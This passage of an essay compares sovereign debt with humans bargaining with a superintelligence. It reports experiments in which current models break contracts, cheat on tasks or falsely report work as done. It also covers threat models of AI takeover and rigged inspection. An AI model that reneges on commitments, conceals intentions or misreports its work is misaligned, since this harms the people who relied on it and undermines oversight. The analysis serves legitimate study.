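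Trade sanctions are harder to find. Mitchener and Weidenmier checked nearly 9,000 records of trade between pairs of countries and found no general fall in trade with creditors after a default, except in cases involving gunboats or foreign financial control. Andrew Rose had found that in the later twentieth century, trade between a defaulter and its creditors fell by about 8 per cent a year and stayed low for some fifteen years. But Martinez and Sandleris, using the same data, found that the defaulter's trade fell with everyone, with no additional fall for creditors, so the cause looks more like a weak economy than a boycott.

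Mitchener and Weidenmier also report that Flandreau and Zumer tested the effect of reputation in the period they study. A year after a settlement, a former defaulter paid 0.9 percentage points more interest than it otherwise would have, and ten years later about 0.45 points more. Flandreau and Zumer judged this penalty smaller than what governments saved by not paying.

### Argentina in the New York courts

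Argentina defaulted around the start of 2002. Three years later it offered its bondholders new bonds, with a haircut that Cruces and Trebesch estimate at 77 per cent. Holders of about three quarters of the debt accepted. NML Capital, an investment fund that had bought some of the old bonds cheaply, refused and sued for the full amount.

NML won in court but struggled to find anything it could seize. In 2012, a judge in New York ordered Argentina not to pay the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid NML, and barred banks from passing on the money. Argentina could afford to pay the holders of the new bonds but was unwilling to pay NML. In 2014, after the US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, Argentina defaulted on the new bonds as well. A new government settled in 2016.

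Benjamin Hébert and Jesse Schreger used these rulings almost as an experiment. A default usually happens when the economy is already in trouble, so it is hard to tell whether the default or the earlier trouble caused the damage. The judge's decisions, however, surprised investors and had little to do with that week's economic news. Each time a ruling unexpectedly favoured the creditors, the market price of insurance against an Argentine default rose sharply. Bulow and Rogoff call this perhaps the biggest breakthrough in the debate, because court rulings should not matter if a country pays only to protect its reputation. The rulings made it more expensive for Argentina to stay out of default, but for two years the government judged the price too high and did not pay.

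In 2012 Greece's private creditors took a write-down of 53.5 per cent on bonds governed by Greek law, but the officials managing the rescue could not force a significant write-down on bonds governed by English law. The government and its reputation were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the law. Greece's parliament could change Greek law but not English law.

When a government can't borrow after a default, the reason may be a loss of reputation, but it may also be the threat of lawsuits. Suppose Argentina defaults on a loan from Citibank and then asks Bank of America for a new one. Bulow and Rogoff point out that Citibank may claim the money when Argentina tries to repay the new loan. Bank of America might therefore refuse to lend even if it trusts the government completely. Schumacher and colleagues found that lawsuits in American and British courts disrupt governments'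 access to foreign credit. The American states of the 1840s remain useful evidence partly because the lawsuit explanation does not apply to them.

### The damage at home

A government may also repay because default would hurt its own economy or its hold on power. The country's banks may hold government bonds and lose money on them, and local companies may lose access to foreign loans. Hébert and Schreger estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of default lowered the value of Argentine companies' shares by about 6 per cent. Because court rulings caused the rise in the probability of default, a recession that had already begun can't explain the fall in share values. But the estimate covers only Argentina, whose legal position was very unusual.

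Studies of many countries provide broader evidence, but separating cause from effect is harder in them. Chamon and Roldán (2023), in *Sovereign Debt Tolerance with Potentially Permanent Costs of Default*, note that most theories assume output recovers when a country regains access to credit, while the evidence suggests that output may never return to its earlier trend. Output also falls further in more severe defaults. A country in a deep slump is more likely to default and to impose large losses on creditors, so some of this damage would have happened anyway.

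Politicians have their own reasons to avoid default. Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza found in 2009 that ruling parties lost 16 percentage points of the vote on average after a default, and that finance ministers were more likely to lose their jobs, though voters may have been punishing the slump that accompanied the default. Paying can also be unpopular. In the 1840s American politicians knew that new property taxes would lose them votes, so Pennsylvania put them off until it was too late to avoid default.

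Foreign creditors' trust matters only indirectly to a debtor that mainly fears damage at home. Kehoe and Cole's reputation spillover could explain some of that damage, if a default makes companies doubt the government's other promises. Much of it could also come from banks losing money on the government's bonds, which would happen whatever anyone believes about the government's character.

### Where opinion stands now

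Graf von Luckner and Horn's results are hard to reconcile with most current models, which attribute a defaulter's loss of output to exclusion from credit, although complete exclusion rarely happens. They want economists to stop treating access to credit as something a country either has or lacks. If other researchers confirm their results, the case for reputation will rest on defaulters getting smaller loans from fewer lenders for a decade or more.

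In 2015 Bulow and Rogoff still favoured explanations based on legal pressure and bargaining, but they doubted that any test could settle the question, because real negotiations involve too many parties and motives, including national pride. They also noted that in reputation models countries borrow in bad times, whereas many real countries borrow as much as they can whenever they can. Mexico's foreign debt, for example, grew more than tenfold in the 1970s and early 1980s, during an oil boom.

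Armijo and Sood (2025) argue in *Norms and Troubled Sovereign International Debt* that a norm they call the sanctity of contract, which most economic models leave out, has shaped debt negotiations for fifty years. Under this norm, a debtor that doesn't pay is at fault, whatever the circumstances. Some officials may pay because they believe this, and others because they expect everyone they deal with to believe it. Armijo and Sood think power and interests matter too. They describe how the International Monetary Fund has coordinated creditors since the 1980s and lent to debtors in trouble, with most of the new money going to repay private lenders.

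The long record counts against one defence of reputation, Hellwig and Lorenzoni's case in which interest is no higher than growth and lenders as a group never collect more than they put in. Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch find that investors in foreign government bonds earned about 7 per cent a year after inflation over two centuries, even counting defaults and wars. Few economies have grown that fast for long. But *Sovereign Haircuts*, which covers 327 restructurings since 1815, puts investors' average loss in a restructuring at around 45 per cent. Complete repudiation was rare. On the whole, governments have paid lenders a great deal of money that nobody could easily have taken from them.

 

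Reputation seems to affect how much a government can borrow and from whom, and legal pressure affects which debts it pays first. Neither has been shown to fully explain why governments repay.

### Governments that did not want another loan

Nearly every government that repaid without coercion had reason to expect to borrow again. Pennsylvania and Indiana were growing, and even the states that wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions continued to borrow. New York's voters, for example, approved new canal bonds in the 1850s. The record is therefore a poor guide to how a debtor would behave if it never needed credit again, which might be true of a self-sufficient superintelligence.

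The Confederacy seems to have kept paying its foreign bondholders because it needed guns. According to *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, it was still paying interest on its foreign bonds in March 1865, a few weeks before its capital fell, although its president had once openly favoured repudiating American states' debts. It can hardly have been thinking about its credit ten years later, but it had issued the bonds largely to settle overdue bills with gun suppliers who had stopped giving it credit.

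Andrew Jackson considered public debt an evil, and his administration paid off the entire US national debt in 1835. Within three years the federal government was borrowing again. A president who doesn't want to borrow can't be sure that later presidents won't, so a country's credit may be worth protecting even when its current leader has no use for it.

Romania's repayment is the hardest case to explain by a wish to borrow again. In the 1980s Nicolae Ceaușescu's government rationed food and heating to export more and pay off its foreign debt. It finished repaying in 1989 and then banned new foreign borrowing. Romania still traded with the West, so it may have feared losing cargoes or trade credit if it defaulted. But Ceaușescu also wanted to be free of foreign creditors' influence, and repaying them was a way to achieve that. A superintelligence too strong for humans to punish would already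 be free of their influence, whether or not it kept its bargains with them.

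## Where does the comparison between a debtor state and a superintelligence fail?

If Ceaușescu had stopped paying Romania's debts, its creditors would have lost only the money they had lent. They would have kept their other loans, offices and homes, and they could have pursued Romania for decades. A superintelligence that broke its promise could keep what it owed humans and also take everything else they had.

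### Creditors who might not survive

A bank can cover the risk of default by charging a higher interest rate. Suppose it lends 1 to each of 100 governments and expects five of them to pay nothing. To earn 5 per cent overall, it must charge each of them about 10.5 per cent. Humans couldn't spread their risk in this way, because they would be staking everything on a single debtor. With the logarithmic utility of the earlier examples, no reward makes up for even a small chance of ending up with nothing.

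Humans might accept a bargain with a superintelligence they distrust if refusing looked worse. Suppose a laboratory is racing a reckless competitor and thinks the competitor's AI has a 60 per cent chance of killing everyone. A bargain that would stop the competitor but has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster then looks like an improvement. Banks rarely face such a choice, since a bank that distrusts a government can usually keep its money.

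Unlike a debtor state, a superintelligence could default in a way that leaves no creditor able to punish it. NML, a creditor, pursued Argentina for more than ten years before a new government settled. If humans were dead or powerless, no one could sue the AI or refuse it a loan. Most proposals for deals with AI exclude this case. LessWrong's *Dealmaking (AI)* lists among the usual assumptions that the AI has no "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way whatever anyone else does.

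### One bargain, and no earlier borrowers

Governments borrow repeatedly, so lenders can start with small sums and lend more as a government proves reliable. But humans could let an AI become a superintelligence only once, because afterwards they would have nothing comparable left to offer.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player often does well with Tit for Tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Tit for Tat deters cheating only if there will be another round. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their essay for If Anyone Builds It that an AI too strong for humans to punish would already be in the last round.

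Lenders to governments can study hundreds of past defaults, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence keep or break a promise. An investor considering a new country can at least look at its neighbours, because all governments need revenue and can lose power. A superintelligence might still keep its promises, but humans would have to judge the risk without the evidence that lenders normally use, and they might not survive to learn from a mistake.

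### Will the system that promised still be there?

A country usually outlives the government that borrowed the money. Its new rulers inherit the same land and taxpayers and normally take on the old debts, though the Bolsheviks refused to pay the tsar's. An AI system can disappear much faster, because its developer may retrain or replace it, or it may rewrite itself or build a successor. The system left to keep a promise to humans may then have little in common with the one that made it.

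Today's models already make promises that they won't be running to keep. For example, a chatbot may offer to remind a user of something tomorrow, although it won't run again until the user writes. For *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later help. Four fairly small models had no tools for acting later and no information about when they would run. They promised the impossible or falsely reported that they had already done the job in 45.9 per cent of their replies. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4 per cent.

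Better models seem to be better at predicting which short-term promises they can keep, but predicting what a superintelligent descendant will want is far harder. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a young AI could make a sincere promise and be wrong about its later self.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to their book, suggests how good behaviour might survive the transition. Each generation of AI would train and check a slightly more capable successor, so no system would have to control one vastly smarter than itself. But even a small risk of losing a promise at each step could add up. If each of 20 generations had a 99 per cent chance of passing the promise on intact, it would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving them all. At 95 per cent each, the chance would be only 36 per cent. A later generation might notice an error and correct it, which would improve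 these odds.

A commenter on the post objected that the plan needs a trustworthy AI to begin with, but Claude still cheats on hour-long programming tasks. The post's answer is that the first system would only have to follow instructions on research tasks much like those it had trained on, and would not yet have to be trustworthy with unlimited power.

### Why would anyone keep a promise that no longer pays?

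Bulow and Rogoff's theorem assumes a debtor that only wants to have more, so it doesn't apply to an AI that values promises for their own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training probably won't produce such an AI, or at least not one whose honour would protect humans.

People are reluctant to cheat someone who has already done their part and can offer nothing more. The standard explanation for why this reluctance evolved is that a good reputation is valuable among people who will deal with one another again. But the benefits of a good reputation lie far in the future, and natural selection has trouble producing an animal that keeps its word only when its reputation is at stake. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. As a result, people sometimes pay debts that the government in Bulow and Rogoff's model would not.

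An AI could get the benefits of a good reputation without a distaste for dishonesty, by working out in each case whether honesty benefits it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with curiosity. A capable AI will investigate things when learning is useful, but it need not enjoy learning for its own sake, as people do when they read murder mysteries. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a system to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent would find the same shortcut as evolution, which made dishonesty distasteful to humans.

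Yudkowsky and Soares also think human honour is too uneven to be a feature of every intelligent mind. The anthropologist Donald Brown lists promises among the things that nearly all cultures have, but not all cultures expect people to keep their promises to strangers. People also often stop honouring agreements once they become much stronger than the other side. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the broken treaties with Native American peoples and the conduct of the East India Company. In the eighteenth century the company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's army, become ruler of Bengal, and soon it was effectively ruling Bengal itself. They acknowledge exceptions, such as Europeans who mostly kept their treaties and rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters. Some people have even chosen death over dishonour, which is hard to explain as a way of passing on one's genes.

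Even if training did give an AI some attachment to promises, they expect it to take a strange form. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, and one result was a taste for ice cream. An AI's attachment might be just as far from what its developers wanted. For example, the AI might satisfy it by making and keeping billions of trivial promises to itself, with no humans involved.

Finally, they accept that a weaker AI may keep its deals. Training can make a model talk like an honourable person, and this "mask" may control much of what the model does. They expect the mask to stop working once the AI is superintelligent, and suggest thinking of the weaker and stronger versions as different people. Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. Similarly, a superintelligence could understand that its younger self had been sincere and still see no reason to keep the promises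 it made then.

### Could trained values last?

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes the comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no such concept. A language model learns early on what people mean by honesty, from an enormous amount of human writing. This makes training more likely to produce an AI that cares about honesty, though an AI can understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith adds that good behaviour learned in training already carries over fairly well to new situations, so people who count a model's bad behaviour as evidence should count its good behaviour too.

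Carlsmith argues that the ice-cream comparison is most worrying for an AI that wants the world to be a certain way and searches for the best way to satisfy that desire. But honesty can be a rule about one's own actions. Someone with a rule against lying asks whether their next statement would be a lie, rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the universe. They would refuse to tell one lie now even if refusing led them to tell five later. An AI with a similar rule about promises would have no wish to make billions of trivial ones. Its idea of a promise wouldn't have to match the human one exactly, as long as it ruled out betrayal in the situations that arose.

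This is a good answer to the ice-cream argument, but it doesn't show that humans should make the loan. Carlsmith mainly discusses AI systems of intermediate ability, whose options humans can still limit. An AI that also had ambitious goals might look for a loophole in its rules that would let it achieve them. If it had promised humans a tenth of the Sun's energy, for instance, it might deliver all of that energy as heat. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated, smarter-than-human AIs to turn down chances to gain power.

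Others also doubt that values disappear as minds become more capable. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that most people still want children, and often their own, despite contraception. Breeding may be a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is, because breeders, like AI developers, choose the traits they want. Dogs have stayed friendly to people for thousands of years, but nobody has bred dogs much smarter than people, so they don't show whether friendliness would survive such a change. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* predicts that motives strengthened late in training will mostly persist into superintelligence. That could go badly if developers had rewarded the wrong motives.

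### An AI that makes itself keep its word

In *Honorable AI*, Kaarel (2025) gives a fuller account of how an AI might come to honour a bargain with much weaker creatures. The account draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds someone stranded in the desert. The driver will take the hitchhiker to town only if the hitchhiker will pay on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker has no selfish reason to pay. A driver who foresees this will leave the hitchhiker in the desert, so a selfish hitchhiker would be better off being the kind of person who pays. The ride, like the bargain with a superintelligence, is a one-time loan that nobody can enforce.

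Kaarel imagines an AI that never lies and can change itself so that it will definitely do something later. Humans ask whether it will protect them in return for its freedom and half of the universe. It can't falsely say yes, and it would lose the deal by saying no. If it wants the deal, its best option is to become an AI that will keep the promise and then truthfully say yes. It would keep its word even if humans couldn't read its mind.

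This would be an exception to the theory of sovereign debt, since the AI would repay without fearing any later loss. But a dishonest AI would say yes too, so humans would still have to find or build an honest one. Kaarel thinks this is much easier than giving an AI human values, and suggests a century of work might be enough. Training a model on tests of integrity probably wouldn't work. Kaarel expects nearly all models that looked honourable on such tests would fail when the real offer came.

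The AI would have to promise to stop anyone from building another advanced AI for 1,000 years, which it might experience as millions of years. It would have to keep its word to creatures unlike itself while changing in ways nobody has tried. It might also feel entitled to lie, because refusing the offer could mean something close to death. Kaarel doesn't recommend starting such a project now and would prefer a very long ban on human-level AI.

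### What do current models do when nobody punishes a breach?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems keep agreements that no court enforces. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) has Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each play a catering company or its customer. A contract sets out the customer's payments and the company's deliveries, which alternate over 11 weeks. Each model is instructed to maximise its own payoff. The experiment covers 180 contracts and 4,860 games.

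In some of the games, the other party was a computer program that kept the contract until it detected that the model had broken it, then stopped dealing with the model. Against this program, the models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived. It earned 366 on average, only about 6 per cent more than the 344 earned by a program that kept the contract.

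Suppliers broke their contracts less often, at rates of 42 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 29 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A program that always tried to comply failed in 3 per cent of games because of bad luck. In one game, Claude delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not make the models more reliable.

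A customer who has received all the food is in the same position as a country whose lenders have nothing more to offer. But the rates fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, when Sajja and Zimmermann made small changes to the prompt, telling the models not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again.

An earlier experiment removes future dealings. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models into six games that last only one round. They told each model that it had publicly announced an action, then asked what it would actually do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 29 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 73 per cent of the opportunities to gain by breaking their word without harming the group, but 38 per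 cent of the opportunities to gain at its expense. However, the researchers chose the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not really made.

Repeated play makes some models keep more of their commitments, but the effect varies by model and by game. In one game in *When Agents Lie* (2026), players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot over ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its commitments in the first round but only 8 per cent in the last, and GPT-5.2 went from breaking 97 per cent to breaking 5 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick broke close to 90 per cent throughout. In another game, about sharing a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent of its commitments in every round.

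These figures shouldn't be read as estimates of how often a superintelligence would default. In the first two experiments the models were instructed to maximise their payoffs, so breaking a promise may have been a way of following instructions, like bluffing at poker. The models were playing for points, and none of them could harm its partner outside the game. Fewer broken promises wouldn't have proved much about a superintelligence either, since even a calculating AI might keep its promises while it was weak.

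The effect of the prompts can support both sides of the argument about trained values. A single instruction makes models much more reliable, which is encouraging on Carlsmith's view because safe AI depends on systems that follow instructions. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, honour that depends on an instruction is part of the mask. Nobody could make a superintelligence obey such an instruction after it had taken control.

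### Could humans inspect the AI before lending?

A government can publish its accounts, but it can't show lenders what it will want in ten years. An AI's mind consists of code and numbers that somebody could, in principle, examine. Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could use this to make deals they would both keep, even if they met only once.

Their institute, MIRI, tested the idea with programs that read each other's code before playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so its conclusion would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, then guarantees that such a proof exists.

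FairBot keeps its side of a bargain without a court, a reputation or any future dealings. Its partner can't gain by planning to cheat, because FairBot would detect the plan and refuse to cooperate. Real AI systems would probably have to rely on something less strict than FairBot's proofs, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligences to be able to make such bargains. Humans couldn't, because they can't understand an AI's mind well enough to predict what it will become.

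Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so buying makes sense only if the car has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. The dealers know which cars work, and most of them can tell when a customer doesn't, in which case they bring out the broken ones. Honest dealers lose business too, because the customer can't tell them from the dishonest ones. Needing a car badly doesn't help the customer, and a laboratory desperate to beat a competitor is in a similar position.

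On one view, a realistic AI might be like a car dealer who is honest only with mechanics. It would keep deals with partners who could tell whether it was going to keep them, and cheat everyone else. It could offer humans tools for inspecting it, but they would have no way to know whether the tools were rigged. Humans would also have to be willing to refuse to release the AI. If they would have released it whatever the inspection showed, its freedom would not depend on its promise.

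*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the same doubts as Assadi about inspection, even between AIs, because systems that learn from large amounts of experience may be as hard to read as brains. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still can't fully explain how they produce its behaviour. An AI could redesign itself to be easier to read, but it might first hide something elsewhere that would help it cheat. The more capable party also has more ways to conceal its intentions.

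The same post suggests that if A trusts B, and B trusts C, then A and C can make a deal through B. Humans could use an AI they understood to vouch for a stronger one, which could vouch for one stronger still. Humans would then depend on every AI in the chain being honest and right about the next.

The most promising difference between an AI and a state is still that humans might be able to inspect the AI. Understanding AI systems better would help humans even if no AI cared about its reputation, and humans could work on this before making any bargain. But knowing whether the present system meant what it said would not be enough, because the debtor would be the superintelligence that system later became.

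### Does it help that the debt could be tiny?

Paying foreign debts can mean higher taxes, fewer imports or, as in Romania, cold homes. A superintelligence, by contrast, might need very little of its resources to keep humans alive. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

A low price alone doesn't give a debtor, or Yudkowsky's billionaire, a reason to pay. Even if the billionaire gave away his $170 billion at random in gifts of $77, he could make only about 2.2 billion gifts. There are far more things than that to spend $77 on, so any particular one would probably get nothing. An AI with modest ambitions might leave humans their sunlight because it had no use for it. But Yudkowsky expects AI companies to treat such a system as a failure and build a more ambitious one.

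How much humans ask for matters much more if the AI cares even slightly about keeping its word. Suppose it would give up a millionth of everything it has to avoid breaking a promise. That is about 2,200 times what it would give up by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. It would therefore keep a promise to leave the gap, but not a promise to hand over half of the universe, as Kaarel proposes, or the significant fraction in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. Humans relying on an AI's honour would therefore do better to ask for little.

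The superintelligence might lose more from the risk that surviving humans would one day build a rival AI than from leaving them sunlight. If it thought there was a one in a million chance of losing everything this way, that risk alone would use up all it was willing to sacrifice for its promise. It could reduce the risk by watching humans closely and stopping them from building powerful computers, but humans who had bargained to be left alone might not consider that promise kept.
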